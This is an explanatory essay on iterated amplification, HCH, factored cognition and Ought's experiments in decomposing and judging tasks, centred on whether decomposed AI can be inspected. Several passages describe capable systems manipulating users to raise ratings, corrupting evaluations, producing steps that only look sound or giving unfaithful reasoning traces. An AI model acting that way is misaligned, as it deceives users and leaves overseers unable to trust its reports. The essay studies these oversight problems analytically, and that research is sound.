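# Amplifying human judgement with many small tasks: HCH, factored cognition, and whether decomposed AI can be inspected

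## Why build a capable system from small tasks

Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who does not see the whole problem. Several proposals in AI safety research use it to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisors could neither do nor assess. The best known is iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Its limiting case is HCH, an idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can divide difficult thinking into short pieces at all.

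Proposals to build a capable system from small tasks rest on two hopes. The first is that enough small tasks, properly combined, might accomplish what no single worker could. The second is that people could oversee such a system, since it seems possible to inspect a system whose every step is small enough for a person to understand. By 2026 this second hope matters in practice, because AI systems now work for hours on a single assignment and delegate parts of it to further copies of a model. The people responsible for the result have a long log of steps from which to judge the work.

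### Work that nobody can judge

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. Sometimes a program can supply one, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. When no program can, people may be able to label images, demonstrate a task or rate a model's attempts at it. For some tasks, neither a program nor a person can provide the signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short article that accompanied the research paper, gives the example of managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. The paper itself gives economic policy and frontier science as further examples. It describes such tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the situation to judge how well somebody else has.

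Christiano and colleagues discuss at length the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human planners' judgements, but those may be far from the best available. The developer could instead train the model to predict how transit systems perform in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

In practice, developers often fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. For example, they may use the satisfaction users report as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. But a capable system that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users, because that can be an easier way to raise the ratings than serving them well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it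 becomes a target. A more capable model does not solve this problem, because supervisors still can't provide enough good judgement, and a better learner will exploit a poor signal more thoroughly.

### Dividing the transit question

A *decomposition* is a division of a task into subtasks, together with a rule for combining their results. A *task tree* is the branching record of a decomposition, with the original question at the root, subquestions below it, and at the leaves the questions that somebody answers directly. Part of the tree for the transit comparison, adapted from the paper's appendix, runs as follows:

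- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of passengers does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people could each carry, and how many are likely to use it?
    - How often will the service break down or run late?
  - Which costs more in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
    - What will maintenance cost over time?
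    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with either design?

The rule for combining answers matters as much as the questions. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates decomposition with multiplication. 384 × 19 becomes 300 × 19 plus 84 × 19, and each product is split again until only trivial ones remain. The answers are combined by addition, so anyone can check any step by hand. The transit tree has no such rule. Whoever combines its answers must decide how to quantify benefits and which risks a city should accept, and these are value judgements. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that the model will learn the values along with the skill. Even so, some steps near the root have no plainly correct answer to check them against.

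*Amplification* makes a more capable system by letting a person, or a model of one, delegate subquestions to several copies of an AI model. In the paper's notation, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is a human expert H combined with copies of the model X. In the transit case, a planner would ask one copy about construction costs, another about underserved districts, and so on, and would use their answers to reach a verdict. Even if the planner's method is so wasteful that ten copies do only 10 per cent better than one, the combination still yields answers worth learning from. The copies need not run at the same time, and they don't have the office politics of a team of ten planners.

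The method needs a person who can divide the work. OpenAI says it assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of any piece of the task, and that a person can do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Evans and colleagues state the first assumption more formally. They sort tasks into levels of difficulty, T₀, T₁, T₂ and upwards, and require that people can break every task at one level into finitely many tasks at the level below. They call this a strong assumption. It plainly holds for multiplication, but whether it holds for transit planning is uncertain.

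A full tree is slow to run, and its size can grow exponentially with the difficulty of the question. *Distillation* avoids running the tree each time by training a single model to reproduce the composite system's answers directly. One call to the distilled model then gives a judgement on the two transit designs without any subquestions. Iterated amplification alternates between building a composite system and distilling it, with each newly trained model serving as the assistant in the next round. The drawback is that the distilled model leaves no tree to inspect. Christiano and colleagues state that training discards the hierarchical decomposition, and that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it.

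### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this assumes the factored cognition hypothesis, which in its loose form holds that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by recursively splitting them into self-contained, interpretable subtasks, each easier to solve than the original. The demanding requirement is that subtasks be self-contained, meaning that a worker can solve one without knowing what it is for. Somebody helping with a hard physics problem, for example, need not know that the problem is about physics. This is much stricter than ordinary division of labour, where the people designing an electric car split up the work but all know that they are designing a car.

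Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but not to answer a technical question about supersymmetry, in a branch of physics the person has never studied. Now the person gets a hundred assistants, each an equally able and motivated copy of that person. Each copy has its own fifteen minutes to work but runs so fast that its answer appears at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every assistant then gets a hundred assistants too, the person has 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, though no helper works for more than fifteen minutes. The question is which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach no matter how many layers one added.

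The short time limit matters for oversight as well as convenience. Someone who works on a problem for a year builds up an understanding that nobody else can see. A worker with fifteen minutes can't build up much, and workers can communicate only through written questions and answers. So in principle, everything important to the result is written down somewhere in the tree.

The same limit poses the greatest challenge to the hypothesis. A student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook brings concepts and hunches that took weeks of earlier exercises to form. A series of newcomers would have to replace all of that with explicit notes. In principle, workers who each follow one simple instruction can together execute any algorithm, but it is unclear whether people who only ever see short pieces of the work could come up with the right one.

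The hypothesis also does not cover inspection. Even if it is true, the trees that solve interesting problems could be too large or too strange for anyone to audit, so the claim that they can be inspected needs a separate argument.

### Process against outcomes

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Ought published in April 2022, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are process-based systems, which follow task decompositions that people can understand and whose reasoning steps people supervise directly. At the other end are outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole and supervise by their final results. *Process supervision* means checking or rewarding the steps by which a system reaches an answer. In the transit comparison, a process supervisor would assess the ridership forecast and the maintenance estimate each on its own merits, while an outcome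 supervisor would score the final recommendation, perhaps by how the network performed a decade later.

People are often confident in something because they understand the process behind it. In 2022 engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan well. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, and no later event will confirm the date. Ought contrasts these cases with MuZero, a game-playing system with three neural networks, one of which looks from its place in the design like a model of the world. That place is poor evidence of what the network does, because training optimises all three together for reward and for consistency with one another, and the network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of the game.

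Ought's second argument is that if developers select a system for high evaluations, and corrupting the evaluation is easier than doing the work, a sufficiently capable system will eventually corrupt it. Ought argues that supervising the process leaves no outcome measure to corrupt. This is partly persuasive, but a reviewer's verdict on a step is also a measure, and a model rewarded for steps that look sound has some incentive to produce steps that only look sound. How much that matters depends on how well the reviewer can judge a step, so the argument works only where reviewers can judge the steps.

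Ought argues that limiting opaque computation, and intermediate state that nobody can interpret, puts people "in a better position to know" what each component of a system is doing. This is a claim of degree, despite Ought's use of "safety by construction" in a heading. People often make the stronger claim that a system can be inspected if it is built from human-understandable steps, but not if it is trained only on results. There are good reasons to prefer the weaker claim. Neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets their internal weights by whatever makes the whole network perform, and a small module in a decomposed system is usually itself a neural network. Many systems also fall between the two extremes. WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering model with web search, worked through recognisable steps but learned its search strategies from ratings of the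 final answers. Ought also regards research on interpreting neural networks as a complement to its own programme, which leaves open the possibility that such research might one day let people inspect an outcome-trained system.

Ought also concedes that there is pressure to give up meaningful decompositions. A team that starts with one can nearly always improve a chosen metric by tuning all the components together, but the tuning erodes what each component means. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones, and the structured systems are now much worse on standard benchmarks. A product could therefore start out inspectable and gradually become less so, even if its diagram stayed the same.

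### Three conditions for inspection

Suppose a developer resists the drift and delivers a task tree in plain language. People can inspect the system through that tree only if it meets three conditions. Its steps must be *checkable*, meaning that a person can judge each one correctly from the information shown with it. People must be able to *localise failures* by tracing a wrong final answer to the step or combination of steps that caused it. The tree must also be a *faithful trace*, a record whose steps actually determined the answer. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold, as an invented example shows.

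A town asks an AI system whether a night bus would cost less than £1 million a year. The system answers yes, and the record shows that the route needs four buses, each costing £200,000 a year to run, for a total of £800,000.

Suppose first that the £200,000 figure appears in the record with no source or breakdown. A councillor cannot tell whether it is right, so the step is not checkable. The true figure turns out to be £300,000, and the service costs £1.2 million. When the itemised accounts come in, the councillor compares them with the record and finds the bad step within minutes. The multiplication did produce the answer, and the fault was easy to locate, but the town had no way of catching it beforehand.

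In another version, the system adds up 600 small estimates for items such as fuel, tyres and overtime, each with its evidence attached. Reviewers correctly judge each estimate to be a fair reading of its evidence. The estimates total £950,000, but the service costs £1,050,000. The accounts record only the total cost, and the shortfall could come from any of thousands of combinations of estimates that were each slightly low but within a reasonable margin. Nobody can tell which estimates caused the error, even though reviewers could check every step and the system really did base its answer on the sum.

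Or the original record might be complete, with invoices to support the £200,000, and the answer might be correct, but the model might have based its "yes" on a line in the mayor's press release. The steps would pass every check because they contain no errors, but the trace would still be unfaithful. An engineer could expose this by changing £200,000 to £400,000 in the record and finding that the answer is still "yes". If the problem goes unnoticed, the model could answer wrongly the following year, when costs have risen and the press release has not changed.

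The conditions depend on one another. If a wrong answer comes with an unfaithful trace, nobody can localise the failure, because its cause is not in the record. Making tasks small mainly helps with the first condition, since a short question with a short context is easier to judge. It does little to make the trace faithful, and it can make failures harder to localise by adding places where a fault might be. The two-layer tree in Ought's thought experiment has 10,101 nodes, counting the person at the root. At five minutes a node, one reviewer would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

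## HCH: an idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves

The tree in Ought's thought experiment stops after two layers of assistants. HCH is the same arrangement with no limit on the number of layers. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, introduced it in January 2016 as an ideal that nobody could build. It is useful for separating two questions about any real system of this kind: whether a tree of people would give good and safe answers if every part worked perfectly and, if so, whether a trained model can come close enough to such a tree.

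### The definition and its recursion

Christiano defines HCH using a man called Hugh and a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he could use the machine. When Hugh asks the machine for help, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

In symbols, let $H(Q, f)$ be the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ when he can consult a machine $f$. HCH is a machine for which

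$$f(Q) = H(Q, f) \quad \text{for every question } Q.$$

Mathematicians call such an $f$ a fixed point. In the notation of the 2018 paper, it is a system $X$ for which $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ gives the same answers as $X$ alone. In this sense, HCH is the limiting case of iterated amplification.

The definition leaves open who Hugh is and how long each copy has to think, so HCH is a family of systems. A tree of careless people with one minute each would differ greatly from a tree of prudent experts with a day each. Time also has to stop for each person while the copies below work, or the person at the top would wait forever.

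In replies that appear inside Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. On this view, a tree of Hughs can only reach conclusions that Hugh could have reached by himself, given long enough. Christiano believes that this is enough, because people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. In 2016 he called HCH the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

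### Variants that somebody could build

Christiano also defined versions that replace the perfect imitation with real systems. For a predictor P, such as a trained model, HCH-P is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH-P. For a learning system A, max-HCH-A is the output A produces when it tries to maximise the rating given by a person who has consulted max-HCH-A. Another version uses predictions from a market in which traders bet on what the person will say.

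HCH-P differs from P's prediction of HCH. To train P for HCH-P, a developer can have a real person answer a question while asking the current system subquestions, then record the person's answer as a training example. Nobody can collect examples of HCH's answers, because nobody can run an infinite tree, so a model that predicts HCH directly would get no correction when it was wrong.

HCH-P is easier to build, but it generally predicts the ideal less accurately. Suppose a question requires fifty sums, and P gets one sum in a hundred wrong. A person who relies on HCH-P for the sums will get all fifty right only about 60 per cent of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. Even if P predicted this person perfectly, it could return a wrong total, because the person's own total could be wrong. A model that predicted HCH directly might avoid the error by adding the numbers another way.

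On the other hand, a reviewer can inspect HCH-P by replacing the prediction at the top with a real person, watching which subquestions that person asks, and comparing the final answer with the one P gave. A direct prediction of HCH is a single answer, with no subquestions that anyone could reproduce.

None of these variants can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would match it. He guessed that max-HCH-A probably could and that the versions based on prediction probably could not. He also thought that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

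### Notes, shared memory and pointers

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu (2018) distinguishes weak from strong HCH by how the people communicate. In weak HCH, people can only question the copies below them and return answers to the person above. In strong HCH, they can also message one another directly, and read and write in a shared external memory. Many people use "HCH" for the weak version, but Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

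Weak HCH is already powerful in theory. Hugh can work for his allotted day, write down his progress, and ask a copy to continue from the notes. A chain of such copies emulates one person who thinks for a very long time. A tree that can emulate one such person can also emulate a team of them, and then a team of teams. Zhu concludes that weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy the size of the United States'. The doubtful part of this argument is the assumption that the notes can carry everything from one copy to the next.

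Some material is too long for any one worker to read. A *pointer* is a short label for such material, which a worker can pass on without opening it. Suppose a transit planner wants to know the yearly cost of tunnel maintenance given in a 900-page engineering report. The planner sends the question to a copy, with a pointer to the report. That copy asks another copy for the chapter on tunnels, gets back a pointer to the chapter, and passes it down with a narrower question. Eventually a copy opens a single page and reads the figure. Ought built Mosaic, a prototype web application, to let people break up questions with pointers in this way.

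These additions make a reviewer's job harder. In weak HCH, an answer depends only on the question, the person and the subanswers below, so a reviewer can trace an error by going down the tree. With shared memory, a worker may act on a note written earlier anywhere in the tree, so the reviewer also needs the history of the memory. Pointers pose a smaller problem. The reviewer can see that a worker passed on a document unread, but has to decide whether the worker should have read it.

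### How the recursion ends

If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, so does every copy of him, and the question is passed on forever without anyone answering it. The recursion ends if each copy answers directly when he can and otherwise asks only questions smaller than the one he received. "Smaller" has to refer to an ordering in which no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever.

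A reader of Christiano's proposal illustrated this with a mathematical conjecture:

1. Hugh looks at the conjecture and cannot prove it. He sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks about each one separately.
2. The copy who receives lemma A cannot prove it either, but could do so with three simpler lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. He asks about those.
3. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it, writes out the proof and returns it.
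4. The copy working on A now has a proof, a disproof or a report of failure for each of his three lemmas. He either writes up his conclusion about A or asks further questions.
5. Hugh receives the results for A, B and C, and does the same for the conjecture.

Some safeguards help where the ordering is unclear. A worker can pass down a count of how many times the question has been split, or the whole chain of questions that led to it. A copy who receives the chain can notice a loop, such as A depending on B, B on C, and C on A. Workers also need to be able to reply that they made no progress. Even with these safeguards, the tree is wasteful, because workers in different branches may unknowingly prove the same lemma thousands of times.

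### Many solutions to one definition

If every chain of questions ends, and Hugh always responds in the same way to the same information, the equation defining HCH has exactly one solution. Hugh answers the questions at the leaves without consulting anyone, those answers determine the answers one level up, and so on to the root. If some chain never ends, the equation may have many solutions. For instance, if Hugh only relays a question, $H(Q, f)$ is $f(Q)$, and the equation becomes $f(Q) = f(Q)$, which any answer satisfies.

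A more worrying example is a "universal answer", a text so persuasive that everyone who reads it repeats it. Suppose the machine answers every question with this text. Hugh consults the machine, is persuaded by the text and gives it as his own answer. The machine has then imitated him perfectly, so it satisfies the definition of HCH. A tree of people who are all convinced of a claim that none of them can prove could also satisfy the definition.

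Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined when its questions are not well-founded, meaning that some chains of questions never end. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out. Answering easy questions directly helps rule it out. If Hugh says "four" to "What is two plus two?" without consulting anyone, a machine that replies with the universal text no longer imitates him.

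Endless recursion also makes it impossible to trace a failure to its source. In the universal-answer case, each copy honestly reports what the copy below convinced him of, and there is no lowest copy who started the text. In a tree that ends, every error starts at some point in the tree, however deep.

### Three million years of thought

An infinite tree is hard to reason about, so another reader asked Christiano about a finite one. Each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the next level, and there are ten levels. Counting the person at the root as the first level, the number of people is

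$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111.$$

At one day each, this comes to about three million years of thought. The work doesn't all have to happen in parallel, because a worker can use the answer to one question when writing the next.

Christiano guessed that such a tree was roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its workers could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader who had asked him also doubted it, arguing that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

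Zhu argues for optimism from the quantity of thinking time available. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120, three such steps down, would need a million times as long, or two billion years. The ten-level tree falls well short of that, but each extra level multiplies its size by about ten, so thirteen levels would give roughly three billion years. The arithmetic is correct, but the premises are guesses about people who think continuously and remember what they learned. They do not show that the same number of years would be enough if divided into separate one-day pieces.

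One reviewer spending five minutes on each person's work would need about 46,000 working years to check the ten-level tree. Reviewers could instead check a random sample. With 10,000 checks, they would almost certainly notice a kind of mistake that affects one step in a thousand, but they would have only about a 1 in 111,000 chance of finding a single bad step, even if it had decided the answer.

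### How much each person may read

A tree with a billion workers is also likely to contain some who go wrong. If one worker in a million did so by chance, the ten-level tree would contain about 1,100 of them. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) describes the worry as an attack on the system, meaning an input that corrupts whoever reads it, so that the reader tries to sabotage the work. The input could be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or something like the doctored images that fool classifiers. A corrupted worker can then corrupt others by putting the same material into further questions and answers.

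John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a large tree would also select for messages that spread. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and reply with a claim that the person at the top supposedly needs to hear urgently. If the case for the claim is gripping, the next worker may send it further up, whether or not it is true. A worker who receives several such messages is likely to send on the most gripping one. The message that reaches the top could be the one that spreads best out of an enormous number, even if every worker meant well.

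One defence is to limit what each person can read. Saunders distinguishes high-bandwidth overseers from low-bandwidth ones. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the material as the time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, and passes on everything else by pointer. Christiano speculated that a set of $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of $10^{30}$ would probably be unsafe. Saunders translates the two sizes into familiar units:

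| Kind of message | About $10^8$ possibilities | About $10^{30}$ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Messages this small make each step easy to check. With $10^8$ possible inputs, a team could in principle examine the right response to every one before the system ran. At a minute each, that would take about 830 person-years, which is feasible for a large organisation, but no organisation could do the same for $10^{30}$ inputs.

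If a team can write down the person's response to every possible input, it can replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should also doubt that an amplified low-bandwidth person could. A translator who sees a whole sentence uses a feel for both languages that she could not fully explain, and she can use little of it when she sees only two words at a time. Christiano accepted that the tree would do worse at some tasks like this, and suggested that it might instead learn to safely use information from outside translators.

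A person recognises a cat in an image at once, but a low-bandwidth tree would have to reduce "this is a cat" to "it has pointed ears", and reduce that to a claim that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at about 60 degrees. It would continue this way down to the brightness of single pixels. Christiano had tried a game in which two players argue about an image this way, and he thought an honest player could quite easily win. Saunders remarks that people then have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system learns this explicit reasoning instead of learning to reason from humans.

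Saunders also described a middle course, in which a research team writes a manual for breaking up questions and a worker called Bob studies and applies it. Bob then acts as a compressed lookup table, because he can handle more cases than the team could write down. Similarly, nobody could list the German translations of all ten-word English sentences, but a school can train people to translate any of them. The system's safety depends mainly on how carefully the team wrote the manual and tested people like Bob, and much less on Bob's own good intentions.

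A critic replied that this gives up much of the original appeal, which was that a system that learned from human reasoning might handle problems its designers had not foreseen. With a table or a manual, the designers again have to foresee those problems. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that a person with a manual can still notice a typing error in a question and answer sensibly. The team could also add a thousand sanity checks to its table. Larger messages leave more room for both this kind of common sense and attacks.

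### Can short pieces add up to expertise?

A tree of workers might reason badly even if none of them is corrupted, and several objections to HCH concern this limit on its capability. If they are right, HCH could give poor answers even when its record is perfectly clear.

One critic compares human understanding to a meeting at which most people sit quietly until they have something to add. For example, a programmer may believe that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. This is only roughly true, but it does little harm, because other knowledge comes to mind unprompted when the code involves file paths or a graphical interface. The critic compares factored cognition to a meeting at which each person presents a report and leaves, so anything they might have added later is lost.

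Copies of one person share everything that person knew beforehand, so any copy who looks at the right line of code can recall the warning about file paths. The bigger problem is that workers don't share what they learn during the task. An engineer may find that the best remedy for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, or that a problem with a chip disappears once somebody rereads what the customer wanted. In a tree, different workers know these facts, and none has a reason to ask what the others know. The tree could send each draft to many workers and ask whether anything they have learned bears on it, but this would require extra questions. The writer the critic was replying to agreed that there was a problem but did not think it was necessarily insoluble.

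A related objection concerns abilities that nobody can put into words. Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, discusses Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which seemed to come to him in flashes. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the whole class of such puzzles.

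Anyone can check the answer, house 204 on a street of 288, because the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. A tree could also find it by trying each possible street in turn. It is much less clear how a tree would think of the continued fraction. Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but sees no reason to expect those steps to reproduce the intuitions behind the results. This matters for supervision because Christiano wanted HCH to be able to find out whatever the AI system it supervises knows. If that system proved theorems as Ramanujan did, HCH would need to match its insight.

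One reply to Zhu was that Ramanujan's thinking might not have differed in kind from that of other great mathematicians, so a tree that could imitate them could imitate him. Another was that HCH could study the theorem-proving system, work out why its methods succeed and then use them. The person who suggested this doubted that it would take little effort. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a fixed multiple of the effort that went into the computation it was examining, but disentangling an opaque method and developing the theory that explains it might take vastly more.

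The discussion under Yudkowsky's *Challenges* contains a more general defence. A tree can replace a flash of insight with a long search through candidate ideas if it can evaluate them safely. It cannot copy a skill that exists only in one trained brain, so it has to learn the skill again from data. The defender accepts this as long as someone who had never learned the skill could still reach it through enough explicit thought. That condition is close to the factored cognition hypothesis itself, so the defence shows what optimists need to believe without giving an independent reason to believe it.

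The participants also disagreed about how short each person's working time could be. One sceptic thought it plausible that many scientists, working for a week each, could safely replicate any human intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to learn what others have found and add to it. But the same person thought that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each, about 190 years of thought in total, could not match one scientist working for a week unless they became "human transistors", carrying out a computation that none of them understood.

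In 2022, Wentworth objected to HCH in what he presented as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and points out that real bureaucracies perform badly even though most of the people in them are trying to help. When a business owner who knows what she wants hires a lawyer who knows contract law, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who knows both. People have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and have found no general solution. Wentworth also cites Ought's relay programming experiment, in which programmers who each had a few minutes mostly failed to build on one another's notes. He doesn't dispute that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he argues that supervising AI in this way requires people to divide almost every problem they meet, and that a single problem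 they can't divide may be enough to make the supervision fail.

Defenders reply that a tree of copies would lack many of the causes of institutional failure. Economists usually explain inefficient firms by assuming that people want different things, but copies share the same goals. Designers could also work out an elaborate procedure once and train every copy in it, whereas a human organisation has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this last point, but thought the proposals should then make it central and test it on people.

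He did not accept that shared goals would remove most of the difficulty, because people who agree on everything still have to work out how their actions affect one another. A participant in the debate supported him with an example from the Covid pandemic. The members of a shared house trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The example shows that coordination takes work even among people with shared aims, but it doesn't rule out that enough labour could do that work. The objection is therefore stronger against trees small enough for developers to run than against HCH itself.

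### Do sound parts make a sound whole?

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a challenge that bears on both capability and inspection. He imagines a series of smart workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop work. He asks how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about curvature without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for somebody to design with it. The workers could follow simple rules to operate a machine that made the discovery, but then only the machine would understand it.

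Yudkowsky calls this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room seems to understand Chinese, although the man inside doesn't. Yudkowsky adds that the man also can't express his own taste when the room is used to order from a restaurant. Similarly, workers who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the system is using it for good or harmful ends. Their good intentions would not affect the outcome, so the system could have harmful aims even if every worker acted honestly.

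Christiano replied that he had never claimed that a system is safe because its parts are. He thought a system becomes dangerous when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still optimise harmfully as a group, and proposed to settle the disagreement by experiment. In the same discussion, a defender of the approach predicted that good demonstrations of people dividing such tasks fairly would probably arrive within one or two years. Two years later, the same person reported reasonable progress on somewhat easier physics problems, but said it had been much slower than hoped.

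Reasonable steps can also produce a bad result in less exotic ways. Zhu imagines a system whose task is to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of workers proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group, told only to increase views, finds that it can do so by counting every view three times. Saunders gives the example of a worker who splits the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into two: what the user's values are, and which action is best according to those values. Both subquestions look sensible, but together they yield an action optimised for a rough model of the user's values, and nobody has asked whether the user would object to it.

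A reviewer can catch either mistake only by seeing more than the worker saw. In the YouTube case, the reviewer needs only the original question about revenue to see that triple-counting is useless. In Saunders's case, the reviewer also has to know why acting on an approximate model of somebody's values is dangerous. For Yudkowsky's workers, the reviewer would have to understand the mathematics that nobody in the tree understands, or divide the work of explaining it among more workers who each have a day.

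## Experiments with people who see only one small piece

How much people can achieve in short, separate stretches of work is partly an empirical question, and Ought began testing it with volunteers in the autumn of 2018. In the first experiments, groups tried to solve problems piece by piece. In later ones, they judged answers written by someone else in the same way, which is closer to what the supervisor of an AI system would have to do.

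### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber ran the first experiment, called Relay. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an idea and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes with a puzzle, a shared document for notes and an online code editor. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then took over the notes and code for ten minutes. The relay continued until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

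In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 puzzles, spent about 48 hours on them and solved four. A slightly different count by Ought (2018), with 98 players and 47 hours, puts the number of turns at 281. The organisers thought that one of their players, working alone, would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. For comparison, these are the longest times that four of the relays could have taken, at ten minutes a turn:

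| Puzzle | Turns | Relay time, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with good progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

Four solutions out of 40 is weaker evidence against factored cognition than it looks. The 47 hours of work averaged about 70 minutes per puzzle, and a lone player might have needed as long. Fifteen puzzles received fewer than five turns, or 40 minutes at most. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and most needed several turns to learn to make the next person's work easier instead of writing as much code as they could. Nobody rigorously compared the relay with solo work, and the organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is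 probably less efficient than one person working alone. The players also worked in sequence, each inheriting everything that earlier players had left, whereas HCH is a tree.

In the longest relay, players had to count the pandigital step numbers below a very large limit. A step number is one whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 45,656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. That error was still there when the 41st player stopped, and it probably contributed to the relay's failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

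A small test would probably have exposed the fault. The smallest number with both properties is 9,876,543,210, which uses each digit exactly once, so a program that forgets the first digit should miss it. If an early player had given this case to a later player, the later player could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the rest. Ought lists tests for subproblems among the strategies that seemed to help.

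Notes also caused trouble. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and used up their turn reading it. Others found a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, and could finish it without understanding the puzzle. Factored cognition needs subtasks like these. Debugging is seldom one of them, because the person looking for a bug doesn't know in advance which parts of the program matter.

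### From producing answers to judging them

Ought was testing trees at the same time. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, each with seven to ten people. Participants mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought expected the same people to learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the sessions had probably not reached the hard part. It also found that the time limit made people frantic, and grew more hopeful about limiting how much each person could read and write.

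In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than completing one, and the same may be true of other tasks. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to produce them with a tree, as long as somebody can tell which are good. Producing answers to interesting questions had also required extremely large trees.

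In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each proposed an answer. One expert was honest, and the other was trying to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six further questions. The experts gave competing answers to each of these, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from, so the judges could trust the quotations.

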